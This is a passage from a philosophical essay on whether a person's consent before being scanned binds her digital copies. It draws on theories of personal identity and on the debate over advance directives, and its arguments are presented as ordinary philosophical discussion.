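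Robert Nozick accepted that whether a later person is you can depend on who else exists. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he proposed the closest continuer theory, on which a later person is you if her characteristics result from yours, she is close enough to you, and nobody else is closer. His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whose members fled the Nazis. Suppose three of them keep meeting in Istanbul and believe that the rest are dead. They can rightly call themselves the Vienna Circle. If they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, they are an offshoot, although nothing about their own meetings has changed.

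Nozick's theory leads to the verdicts most people would probably reach first. The woman at home has Ana's mind and body, and the copies have only her mind, so the woman at home is Ana. If the scan had killed her and the firm had started a single copy, that copy could be the closest continuer, and so the person who signed. Ten equally good copies would tie, so none would be Ana. In Soma, Mark Sarang follows similar reasoning when he kills himself so that his self can continue only in his copy on the ARK.

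As a test of consent, however, the theory gives the firm a motive to kill its customers. A copy has the same memories and is just as bored at hour 50 whether Ana is alive or dead, so it is hard to believe that the copy has a complaint only if Ana is alive. A follower of Nozick could reply that someone's legal position often depends on facts about other people. For example, a second wedding is bigamy only if the first spouse is still alive. But bigamy laws protect the first spouse, whereas the copy's claim against 950 more hours of typing protects the copy, and Ana's death would not make those hours any easier.

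### Animalism and Schneider's objections

Olson thinks all of these theories go wrong by looking at the mind. He is the best-known defender of animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. One argument for it is that the animal in Ana's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ana is something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it's unclear how she could know which of them she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this the too-many-thinkers objection.

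In his essay on uploading, Olson argues that we seem to be material things, and that a material thing can replace all its parts over time but not all at once. Nobody could send a stone or a dog by telegraph. A scan may kill the organism or leave it unharmed, but either way the organism stays where it is and only information goes to the computer. On this view, none of Ana's copies is Ana, however many there are and whatever happens to her.

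Olson also shows how awkward it is to say that a copy can be the original. In one of his stories, the British Wittgenstein Society wants to use a brain scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died in 1951, to create a replica and question it. They want only a replica because they fear the questioning will be traumatic and think the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants to bring back the man himself. Yet there is nothing the two societies could do differently to get these different results. If Wittgenstein had left a letter agreeing to a revival, both societies would be running the same program, but the Austrians would cite the letter and the British would say it had nothing to do with their replica.

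Animalism implies the opposite of Locke's verdict on *Severance*. The office self is the same animal as the outside self, so the office self did sign, although he can't remember it. An animalist could agree with Mark, one of the employees, whom Manninen quotes as saying that there is no "other one" because he does the job himself.

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches Olson's conclusion about uploads without claiming that we are animals. In *Artificial You* (2019), she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a potentially fatal brain condition, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body. The android wakes up with his memories, but Jake finds that he is still in the old body. Schneider objects that ordinary objects travel through space along a continuous path. Jake's brain never left his skull, so his mind would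 have had to jump to the android. Destroying his brain during the scan wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change what happens in the android.

In an earlier paper with Joseph Corabi, Schneider argued that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that no material thing can have such a gap. Olson agrees that uploading fails but says he can't understand their argument that such gaps are impossible. He suspects that uploading fails instead because a thing has to help cause its own continued existence.

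In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers gives arguments for and against the view that a person survives uploading. If Dave's biological self survives the scan, his digital self doesn't seem to be Dave, and it's hard to see how killing the biological one could change that. But suppose a machine replaces one per cent of Dave's brain at a time. He seems to survive each step, so he should survive all hundred, and by then he is an upload. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading offers the best chance of survival. It also offers the best conditions for consent, at least if Dave stays awake and can stop the process partway. But if the firm then copies the finished program ten times, Dave has the same problem as Ana.

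### Lewis and branching identity

Of the views discussed so far, only Locke's criterion lets the firm say that all ten copies signed, but it leads to a contradiction as soon as there are two copies. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis found a consistent way to say that all ten signed.

Lewis thinks of a person as extended through time and made up of short segments called person-stages, each of which walks, talks and has beliefs for as long as it lasts. A person is a series of stages that are all psychologically related to one another and that isn't part of any longer such series. Ana's life branches eleven ways on Tuesday, so there are eleven such series, one ending with the woman at home and ten with copies. All eleven include the stages from Monday, so on Lewis's view eleven people were sitting at the firm's desk all along, sharing one body and one train of thought. Olson compares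 such people to railway lines that share a track before diverging.

On this account, there was more than one person all along, so no single thing becomes two. Each of the eleven signed, with the same hand at the same moment, so a copy can't complain that somebody else signed for her. Lewis's view also fits what the dates suggest in "Lena". Every copy of Acevedo shares his stages up to the scan in 2031 and none after it, so the copies agreed to whatever he had agreed to by then but took no part in his later approvals.

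Defenders of branching identity reach a similar result without saying that Ana was more than one person. They hold that one person's identity can continue in several streams of consciousness. Keith Wiley argued for this in *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading* (2014), as did Michael Cerullo in 2015. Cerullo sets the threshold for a branch at half of the original's psychological structure, because people can live with one hemisphere. He also imagines devices taking over from a person's neurons and handing back control every 30 milliseconds. If identity stayed with the neurons, new people would keep appearing in the middle of a thought, and none of them could report that anything was wrong. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends the same view against the common belief that a person's stream of consciousness stays only with the original body.

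Salisbury comes close to this in her discussion of Soma on the Blog of the APA. She thinks that the Simon left on the seabed and the Simon on the ARK are equally the man who sat down for the scan. The one on the seabed naturally wishes he had been the one to go. Salisbury doubts that this wish is rational, because if things had been the other way round, a Simon would still be on the seabed in the same situation.

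Other philosophers appeal to the difference between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that an upload preserves the type but not the token, and that this may be worth having. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's account and uses the distinction to deal with legal and moral responsibility after a split. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, as a type is. The firm might say that the signer was Ana the type, so every token of her is a party to the contract. But Olson objects to the related idea that people are patterns, since patterns don't change or do anything. If a pattern can't sign a form or get tired, then the signer on Monday was a particular woman, and the one who is tired now is a particular copy.

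### Does the consent carry over?

Lewis's view is the most useful of these to the firm, because it makes the signature literally the copy's own. Oddly, it also makes the number of signatories depend on the future. If the firm's building had burned down on Monday night, only one person would have signed. If Ana's second form leads to twenty more copies from Tuesday's scan, thirty-one people signed on Monday. Parfit objects that Lewis counts someone as two people because of what will happen later, even though that person is now just like any other single person. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

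What the eleven people agreed to is a bigger problem for the firm, because of Lewis's own reply to Parfit. Parfit objects that if one of two stage-sharers wants to survive, the other's survival doesn't help him, because the other is the wrong person. Lewis answers in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) with a case in which one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives on for many years. He argues that the one who dies early couldn't have had a wish for himself alone, because the shared stage does the thinking for both and can't want different things for each. The thought "let me survive" rests on the false assumption that only one person is thinking it. The stage-sharers can only have a plural wish, either that at least one of us should survive or that all of us should.

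The same applies to consent. Ana's thought on Monday was roughly "I'll take the fee and go home, and they'll do the typing." If eleven people shared that thought, it went wrong for all of them in the way Lewis describes, and ten of them ended up typing. They shared a single decision, so none of them could have waived a claim only for herself. To waive the copies' claims, they would have had to agree to something like "ten of us will type and one will go home, and each of us accepts that she may be one of the ten." Ana didn't agree to that. So on Lewis's theory the copies did sign the agreement, but they have a serious defence against being held to it, because someone who doesn't realise that she will undergo a procedure herself hasn't given informed consent to it.

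Ana would have given better consent if she had believed in Soma's coin toss, even though that belief is false, because she would have accepted when she signed that she might be the one at the desk.

The fee is further evidence of what Ana had in mind. She took it in return for an afternoon, and she would surely have asked for much more if she had expected to do 10,000 hours of typing herself. Olson makes a similar point with an example in which kidnappers scan him, create a copy in a computer, and let him choose whether they torture the copy or the man with his body. If an upload had everything he cares about in his own survival, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the copy. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the copy's stages belong to him even on Lewis's theory, though he admits that his reaction may be mistaken.

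The firm could address much of this with a better form. It could explain to Ana that ten people who remember reading the form will wake up at a desk, that each will have as good a claim as anyone to be the person who read it, and that someone else will get the fee. If Ana understood this and signed, she would be giving the best consent an original could give for her copies. On Lewis's view, it would be the copies' own consent, given in advance, though an animalist would still say that only Ana had consented.

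### The symmetry argument

Even consent of that kind would cover only what Ana agreed to before the scan. If branching identity is right, the woman at home and the copy begin to diverge as soon as the copy starts, and Cerullo accepts that they become different selves. Both continue the woman who signed on Monday, but neither continues the other. This leads to an argument against permissions that an original gives after the scan:

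1. The original and the copy descend equally from the person who was there before the scan.
2. If a later decision by one of them binds the other, it must do so because of how the two are related.
3. The relation is the same in both directions.
4. So a permission that the original gives after the scan has no more authority over the copy than the copy's permission would have over the original.

Suppose that on Wednesday a copy signs a form that lets the firm fetch Ana from home and put her to work for 1,000 hours. The copy remembers agreeing to the scan as clearly as Ana does. Ana would say that the copy has no right to volunteer her. If so, she has no right to volunteer a copy for emergency calls that same Wednesday. By the same argument, the approvals that Acevedo gave after 2031 and Simon's deathbed gift of his scan give the copies no reason to accept what happens to them.

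The same applies when an original withdraws consent. Acevedo's wish to have every copy deleted has no more authority over a copy who wants to live than that copy's wishes have over Acevedo. The copies may have very good reason to complain, but he can't decide for them that they would be better off dead.

The firm might reply that Ana owns the scan, just as she owns her house. After a split, somebody has to get the house, and giving it to the person with the original body is a convenient rule. In *Mindscan*, the android instead takes over Jake's name and property, and the company sends the original to live on the Moon. Either rule might work for houses, but neither implies that the one who gets the house may decide how the other spends her days.

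An animalist would reject the first premise. On this view, Ana is the animal who signed on Monday, and the copy is a new individual with her memories. The two don't descend equally from the signer, because Ana is the signer. The copy therefore has no more right than a neighbour to send the firm to fetch Ana.

But the neighbour has no right to put Ana's copies to work either, and on the animalist's view Ana is as separate from them as the neighbour is. So the animalist, while denying the symmetry, must still agree that Wednesday's permission doesn't waive the copies' claims. The real disagreement is over whether the copies signed Monday's form, as Lewis's view implies, or didn't, as Olson's does. To give Ana any authority over the copies, an animalist would have to show that she is something like their guardian.

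### What philosophers and other people believe

A court is unlikely to settle the metaphysics, so it may help to know which views people hold. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether someone survives a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter. About 40 per cent of respondents leaned towards death and 35 per cent towards survival. For mind uploading, about 54 per cent leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival. Some of the difference between the two results may come from philosophers who doubt that a program can be conscious.

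PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes uploading as "brain replaced by digital emulation", so the philosophers were asked about a case in which the original brain is gone. Ana still has her brain. Someone who accepts Nozick's theory, for example, could answer "survival" and still deny that Ana's copies are Ana.

Other people seem much more willing to accept that one person can become two. Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* reports six experiments with 656 participants. In the first, a man called Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth because he wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. His house on Earth is then empty, a figure steps out on each planet, and each woman hugs the one who arrives. Seventy per cent of the participants who read this version said that Derek hugged both women. Asked where he was, 56 per cent ticked both Venus and Mars,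 compared with 2 per cent of those who read a version with only one arrival.

Weaver and Turri then tested whether the result would hold if they changed the story. When each half of Derek's brain went to a different body, 73 per cent still said that he hugged both women, although average agreement that both were hugging the same Derek wasn't significantly above the midpoint of the scale. They worried that readers might be answering this way because they didn't want his wife or mother to lose him, so they compared a story about fetching his children with one about fetching a shirt and trousers, and found no significant difference. It also made no significant difference whether the two Dereks stayed apart for a second, an hour or a week, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five. In a shorter version with the times spelled out, 88 per cent agreed that the same person had fetched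 both garments.

These results are a problem for philosophers who say that our ordinary concept of a person rules out being in two places at once. They are less useful to Ana's firm, because Derek's original body never stays behind and neither Derek suffers so that the other can benefit. Nobody asked the participants whether the Derek on Venus could agree to something for the Derek on Mars. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2021) point out that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English. People say that a man isn't the same person he was as a boy, yet they call him "he" throughout when they tell his life story. Some of the people who told Weaver and Turri that the same person was on two planets may have meant only that both arrivals had Derek's memories and character.

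| Theory | Are the ten copies Ana while she is alive? | Is a single copy Ana after a destructive scan? | Consequence for Monday's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke: memory | Yes, but this leads to contradiction | Yes | Every copy signed; an office self who can't remember signing did not |
| Psychological continuity with no branching | No, and strictly the woman at home isn't either | Yes | Nobody now alive signed, unless there is only one continuer |
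| Williams: reduplication | No | No | The form waives no copy's claims |
| Nozick: closest continuer | No, the woman at home is | Yes, if she is close enough | A copy signed only if Ana is dead and no other copy is as close |
| Olson: animalism | No | No | The form waives only Ana's claims; an office self did sign |
| Schneider: continuous path | No | No | The form waives only Ana's claims |
| Lewis: shared stages | No, but each shared her stages before the scan | Yes | Every copy signed, but most were mistaken about what would happen to them |
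| Wiley and Cerullo: branching identity | Each continues the Ana of Monday | Yes | Monday's consent carries over as far as it was informed; later permissions do not |

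## If identity is not what matters: Parfit and his critics on earlier and later selves

A judge might work through all of these theories and still be unable to say whether the copy is Ana. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that this would matter much less than it seems. He thinks someone could know everything that will happen to Ana and her copies without having decided which of them to call Ana, and that Ana should care about how their minds connect with hers. Those connections come in degrees, so if her authority over the copies rests on them, it may too.

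### What happens when a man divides

Parfit starts with operations that seem easy to judge. If surgeons put a man's healthy brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain has died, the man wakes up in a new body. People also survive strokes and injuries that disable half the brain, so he would survive if the surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the rest. Parfit assumes that either half can do everything the whole brain did. Now suppose the man is a triplet, and the surgeons give one half to each of his brothers. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life.

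The man may have died, or he may be one of the two resulting people, or both. It's hard to believe that he has died, because he would have lived if only one half of his brain had survived, and a second success can't make the outcome worse. He can't be only one of them, because the other has just as good a claim to be him. Saying that he is both could mean that he is now one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit grants that this is coherent, but he imagines the pair meeting years later, failing to recognise each other and playing tennis. We would have to say that a man was playing against himself and thought he was playing a stranger. Saying that he is both could also mean that the two people together make up a third. A duel between them would then involve three people, and if one shot the other dead, it would be unclear how many were left.

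Parfit thinks these are different descriptions of one outcome, not rival possibilities. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew which members went where may have had nothing left to find out about whether the old party survived. Parfit thinks the best description of the divided man is that neither survivor is him, since he can't be identical to two people and it would be arbitrary to pick one. But he needn't dread the operation as he would dread death. His relation to each survivor is the same as it would have been if the other half had died, in which case he would have lived. Refusing to divide because neither survivor would be him would be like refusing a drug that doubled his lifespan, except that the extra years here run side by side.

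Parfit expresses this as an equation, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity. R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, and Parfit thinks any cause will do, including a machine. U is uniqueness, which means that R links the earlier person to only one later person. The existence of a second later person doesn't change R itself, so U can add only a little, and most of what people want from survival must come from R. The no-branching clause implied that Ana ceased to exist on Tuesday, which sounded absurd. Parfit can accept this implication because he thinks ceasing to exist in this way is about as good as living on.

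But Parfit is discussing what someone should want for himself, and the firm needs an argument about what someone may impose on his successors. Parfit noticed that a man about to divide can form plans that both successors will inherit, such as that one will roam the world and the other will stay at home. But if he is torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting alternative, he can't solve his problem by leaving the duty to one successor, who will be just as torn and will ask why he has to be the one to do it. Ana left the typing to ten successors and the fee to the eleventh. All of them inherited her plan, but also her preference for being the one who goes home.

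### The man on the branch line

In that operation, the original doesn't live to meet his successors. Parfit's Branch-Line case is closer to Ana's. A man often travels from Earth by a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars. Then a new scanner doesn't destroy his body but damages his heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. He talks by video to the replica, who promises to love his wife, look after their children and finish his book. The man finds this only a little consoling.

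Parfit thinks it should console him much more. The replica continues the man's mind as it was that morning, and only the time since then will be lost. Parfit compares this to a sleeping pill he used to take, which left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half of it. That half-hour was a mental branch that led nowhere, so if he solved a problem during it, he had to leave himself a letter. Few people would be afraid to fall asleep at the end of that half-hour. Parfit admits that the Branch-Line case is one of those where his view is hardest to believe.

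In Ana's case, the copies are on the short branch, because the firm will delete them at hour 1,000 while she lives on. The firm could use Parfit to argue that a copy loses very little by being deleted, since Ana still has everything the copy had up to Tuesday. But Parfit limits the argument to brief overlaps. He considers an overlap of ten minutes trivial, but thinks a replica who has lived his own life for forty years is a poor substitute for surviving. A thousand hours, about six weeks without a break, falls between the two, and he gives no rule for such cases. The argument also doesn't defend the work itself, because Ana's pleasant evening at home doesn't make a copy any less bored at hour 700.

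Parfit's view is awkward for Ana too. If her relation to each copy contains nearly everything that matters in survival, then on Monday she had nearly as much reason to fear the typing as if she were going to do it herself. She treated it as somebody else's problem, much as a boy who takes up smoking treats the old man who will get the cancer. Parfit thinks such behaviour is morally wrong, even though we can't always call it irrational, because the boy's future self can't defend himself and people shouldn't do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He concludes that autonomy doesn't include a right to impose great harm on oneself for no good reason. So even if the firm calls the copies Ana's future selves, her signature may not be enough to license work that would seriously harm them.

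### An hour, a year and thirty years

Parfit counts psychological connectedness as strong if at least half as many direct links hold over a day as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. He thinks it would be a mistake to care only about continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, because a person could keep the chain while losing every memory and attachment she has now.

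Suppose Ana's form had no end date and the firm kept one copy running. After an hour, the copy's psychological connections to the woman who signed are almost complete. She remembers the pen, still thinks the fee was fair and still intends to go home for dinner. She is as close to that woman as anyone is to the person they were the day before.

After a year, the copy remembers signing, and probably has the same sense of humour and the same opinion of her brother-in-law. But she has had to give up most of Ana's intentions, because they were about a life she can't return to, and she has acquired new habits and dislikes at the desk. A year like this would probably break more psychological connections than an ordinary year, although Parfit offers no way to measure how many.

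After thirty years the chain is still unbroken, so a judge who looked only at continuity would find the copy as closely tied to Monday's Ana as she was at hour 1, though little else connects the two. If Ana was thirty when the firm scanned her, the copy has spent half of her remembered life as a clerk. She may recall the signing only as a story she has told herself many times. In Parfit's terms, Monday's Ana is one of the copy's more distant past selves. The Ana at home has also aged thirty years and may have almost as little in common with the woman who signed.

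The links could disappear entirely if the firm saved a copy at the end of each job and made the next copy from her. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, starting with Eve. The fiftieth in line, Quinquagesima, is continuous with Eve but has none of her memories or ambitions. It would be strange to treat a form Eve signed as Quinquagesima's consent.

Time in storage does not change this. If the firm first starts a copy from Tuesday's file in thirty years, she wakes at hour 1. Likewise, a copy of Acevedo started in 2060 is psychologically much closer to the volunteer of 2031 than Acevedo himself is by then. The copy is the one who can still say what that volunteer was willing to do, if anyone can, and he soon revolts when given menial work.

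### Whether the authority of consent fades

Parfit thinks some moral relations weaken as connectedness weakens. His example is a ninety-year-old man, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit says the man may no longer deserve punishment, just as a minor accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender. He finds it plausible that commitments weaken in the same way. If so, it seems that Ana's consent should have less authority over the copy after a year than after an hour, and very little after thirty years.

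If consent is a waiver, it's hard to say what a partly authoritative consent would permit, because making the copy type either wrongs her or doesn't. Perhaps the scope of the consent would shrink, so that after a year it still covered an hour of filing but not a full day. Or the consent might count for less against other considerations, so that an objection too weak to stop the work in the first week would stop it in the tenth year. The simplest rule would keep the consent in full force for a fixed period and then end it. Parfit cites statutes of limitations as a rule of this kind for crimes, and the NO FAKES bill's ten-year limit on licences would do something similar for replicas.

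But none of these helps the copy who refuses at hour 50. She has been awake for about two days, and her connections to the signer are nearly as strong as they will ever be. If the authority of consent depended only on connectedness, Ana's consent would bind this copy almost completely. That can't be right, because Ana herself, who was even closer to the woman who signed, could have got up from the scanner on Tuesday and changed her mind. People can normally withdraw consent a minute after giving it. So closeness doesn't make earlier consent binding on someone who now refuses, although distance may be a further reason why it isn't binding.

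A rule based on connectedness alone would also encourage the firm to keep the copy from changing. If the firm restarted her from the file every evening, she would never differ much from Monday's Ana, so its authority would never fade.

### The Russian and his wife

In Parfit's best-known case about commitments, a young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks for her consent.

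Normally, the person who receives a promise can cancel it. If I promise you a lift to the airport, you can tell me not to bother. A friend who has promised a smoker never to give him cigarettes can still refuse when he begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. But Parfit supposes that the Russian's mind is clear. The Russian did tell his wife in advance to ignore him, but that doesn't stop him from releasing her later. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks the wife can still believe that her promise binds her, but only if she thinks she made it to someone else. On that view, she promised the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her, just as a friend who has died can't release someone who promised to look after his children.

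The firm might find this case useful. It could add a clause to Ana's form saying, "If a copy asks to stop, she is no longer the person I was, and you should ignore her." When a copy asks to stop, the manager could say that he is keeping his promise to Ana and that only Ana can release him from it.

The comparison with Parfit's Russian has several problems. His wife would break a promise if she let him revoke the gift, but Ana's consent only permits the firm to use her copies, so the firm betrays nobody by not using them. If the firm also promised Ana that it would keep the copies working, that promise can't give it a right against them that it didn't already have. The Russian is also giving away land, and Sun thinks gifts can be irrevocable but consent to what others do to one's body can't. Sun could therefore side with the wife and still let the copy go.

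The clause also undermines itself. The wife can refuse her husband only if the middle-aged man is, for this purpose, a different self from the young one. But then it is unclear why the young man had the right to give away the middle-aged man's estate. Parfit notes that a person can promise to help you and all your later selves, but doubts whether she can promise on behalf of all her own later selves, since people can seemingly commit only themselves. If the copy is too different from Ana to release the firm, she is also too different for Ana to have bound her. If she is the same self, then her latest word should count, as the general's does.

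The firm could reply that Monday's form was a promise to work as well as a consent, and that only the person who receives a promise can cancel it, so the copy can't release herself any more than a debtor can cancel her own debt. This is a better argument, but even an ordinary employee's promise to work has limited effect. Courts generally won't force someone who breaks an employment contract to keep working, though they may make her pay damages. Here, Ana received the money, so the firm should ask her if it wants some of it back.

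The copy at hour 50 still has Ana's ideals, and she dislikes typing for the same reasons Ana would. Parfit warns that people can use talk of successive selves insincerely, like a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. A firm that declares the copy a new person as soon as she complains is doing the same thing.

The case does suggest that earlier wishes might have a real claim when someone's later judgement is clouded. Disputes over advance directives in medicine are often about this, but boredom at hour 50 doesn't obviously cloud someone's judgement.

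### Acting as one agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard disputes that a person's earlier and later selves can be separated like this. She argues that Parfit is wrong to look for a person's unity in what connects their experiences, because this treats people mainly as subjects of experience. She bases their unity instead on their need, as agents, to decide what to do. If the two halves of your brain sent your limbs conflicting orders about whether to stand up, you could not act. The halves must settle on one course of action because they share one body. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as having reasons for choosing among your desires, instead of waiting to see which is strongest.

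The same need extends over time, because careers, friendships and even exercise make sense only for someone who expects to be there to continue them. The person acting now therefore has to identify with the one who will carry on. Korsgaard concludes that people are each one person because they have one life to lead, which reverses the usual explanation. Parfit compares a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together on their territory in certain ways. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, because citizens form a state only when they adopt a way of making decisions together.

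Korsgaard's argument explains why the original Ana should usually stand by what she decided on Monday. She has one body, and could hardly run her life if each day's self ignored the last. The argument doesn't give her ten copies the same reason, because they and Ana can all act at once without getting in each other's way, so nothing forces them to act as one agent. Korsgaard allows that technology might change the basic unit of agency, and that separate people can become a single agent for some purpose. Eleven Anas who shared the fee, took turns at the desk and voted on new work might be such an agent, but Ana's form doesn't give the copies a vote.

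In *Severance* the two selves share a body but take turns using it, so they can leave their differences unsettled for longer than two halves of a brain could.

Schechtman (2007), in *Diversity in unity*, thinks Parfit and Korsgaard are each partly right. People have to identify with their future selves to make plans, but they also have to deal with those selves as if they were other people, who may forget the plan or stop caring about it. She distinguishes willing something now from willing it for later, because a decision to act next month requires the person to choose again when the time comes. She quotes Sartre's description of making an appointment with oneself and fearing that one won't turn up, or will no longer want to. On this account, Ana's decision on Monday needed a second endorsement from whoever sat down at the desk, which she could predict but not give in advance.

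Schechtman is better known for the narrative view she set out in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). She argued that people make themselves persons by understanding their experiences as parts of an unfolding life story. The story has to fit the basic facts, and people must be able to explain parts of it when asked. She later compared a life to a piece of music, according to *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*. Both have a structure that takes time to unfold.

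The copy can tell a coherent story in which she signed a form on Monday, sat in a scanner on Tuesday and woke up at a desk. The woman at home can tell the same story, except for the last part. If the copy says, "I was an idiot to sign that", she is treating the signing as part of her own life. This doesn't confirm her consent, although the firm may be tempted to take it as an admission. People regularly own decisions in order to reverse them, as a man might when he says he was an idiot to get engaged.

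### Consent, blame and compensation

The manager may instead argue that the copy can't disown the one act of Ana's that is inconvenient, since she takes pride in Ana's exam results and feels guilty about a friend Ana let down. This argument assumes that all of these attitudes depend on a single relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains why philosophers have often thought so. It seems right to hold someone responsible for a past action only if she is the person who did it, and identity seems to matter in much the same way for the special concern people have for their own futures.

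Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, rejects the assumption and argues that responsibility, compensation and self-concern may each relate to personal identity differently, so an answer about one needn't settle the others. Suppose Ana had cheated a customer on Sunday. Her copy remembers cheating the customer and has the same greed that led Ana to do it, so blaming the copy makes some sense. Now suppose a careless driver had injured Ana's back that day. Compensation for the pain should go to the woman who still has the injured back, even though the copy remembers the accident equally well.

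Consent may depend on yet another relation. Only the holder of a claim can waive it, and the claim against being kept at a desk belongs to whoever would be sitting there. The copy may be close enough to Ana to share her guilt for past acts, but it doesn't follow that Ana could give up the copy's claims in advance. The manager therefore can't infer that the form is valid from the copy's feelings of guilt. For the same reason, the copy can refuse to type without denying her connection to Ana's past.

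Hummel (2018) also argues, in his St Andrews doctoral thesis *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, that philosophers have exaggerated how much practical questions depend on identity. Some of his cases concern transformative treatments, which can change a patient's experience in ways nobody can fully imagine beforehand. One is the cochlear implant, which gives deaf people a sense of sound. Parents often have to decide whether a child should have one. Hummel argues that such a choice can be rational even if the person who makes it isn't the one it transforms. He also argues that informed consent matters just as much when the decider can't picture the result, whether she is deciding for herself or for someone else.

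Waking up as a copy is extremely hard to imagine. If Hummel is right, the firm can't use that difficulty to justify telling Ana less, or avoid its duty to inform her by arguing that the copies are other people. Ana needed to know what would happen to the copies whether or not they were her. However, a parent who decides about a child's implant already has authority over the child, which a neighbour wouldn't gain just by being well informed.

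## Can earlier consent bind a later self who objects?

Suppose the judge accepts the firm's claims that the copy is Ana, that the signature is hers, and that on Monday she understood what would happen to her. She has now typed for 50 hours and wants to stop. In medical research, her wish to stop would be enough. According to Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, American guidance requires researchers to stop all activities involving a volunteer who leaves a study completely, even showing her images on a monitor and timing her responses, which is similar to clerical work.

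The firm therefore needs an exception, a case where someone's earlier decision rightly overrules what she says now. Doctors already act on two such exceptions. Someone can leave an advance directive, instructions for her care if she loses the ability to decide. And in some countries, someone with a recurrent mental illness can ask her doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time.

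### Margo's directive

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, wrote about visiting Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped about from day to day, and he called her "one of the happiest people I have known". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made her famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asks us to imagine that Margo had signed a directive while she was well, asking to be given only palliative care if she ever developed dementia (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

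Dworkin concludes that the doctors should let Margo die. He distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are about how life feels, such as enjoying a sandwich or not getting bored. Critical interests are about whether what one values comes about, even if one never feels the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who loves his wooden boat. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia is also a critical interest. Dworkin thinks the interests she chose while she could run her own life remain her most important ones for as long as she exists, even if they no longer mean anything to her. He calls her right to have others respect the decisions she made then "precedent autonomy".

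This looks useful to the firm because boredom is a typical experiential complaint. If Ana meant the fee to pay for her father's nursing home, the manager can claim to be protecting what she cares about most from a passing mood.

But Dworkin gives the earlier self this authority only if the later self has lost the general capacity to act from her own character and convictions, and didn't change her mind while she still had it. Being unable to follow a complicated medical choice isn't enough. The copy has lost none of her capacities, and she knows about her father. If she decides that the nursing home isn't worth another 950 hours of invoices, she is weighing her own critical interests, as Dworkin wanted people to be able to do.

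Dworkin's critics think that even he gives a person's earlier wishes too much weight. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, argued in 1986 that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future, so doctors should ask what is best for the patient as she is now. The example of the sailor's boat is a fair reply to that. An objection she made in 1995 is harder to answer. A surgeon has to make sure that a patient understands an operation before she agrees to it, but people can sign a directive about dementia without anyone checking that they know what dementia is like.

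And not everyone who signs a directive wants it to be final. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly they would want others to follow their directives if they developed Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-nine per cent would allow no leeway to override them, while 31 per cent would allow complete leeway. The firm never asked Ana how much leeway she would allow.

Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that Dworkin fails to distinguish the ability to have values from the ability to work out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too forgetful to manage her own affairs and still love her family. Perhaps she once prized her independence above everything and wanted no treatment to prolong her life with the disease, but now she doesn't care about independence and wants to see her grandchildren. For Dworkin, her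 old wishes prevail because she can no longer govern herself. Jaworska thinks the woman's present interests prevail because she still values something, and that whoever decides for her should help her act on it.

Other philosophers require even less mental capacity for a person's present wishes to count. Seana Shiffrin thinks that anyone who can make choices has some claim to control her own experience. Eric Vogelstein argues, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. These philosophers disagree about how much capacity a person must have lost before her earlier self can overrule her, but none of their arguments supports overruling someone who has lost none.

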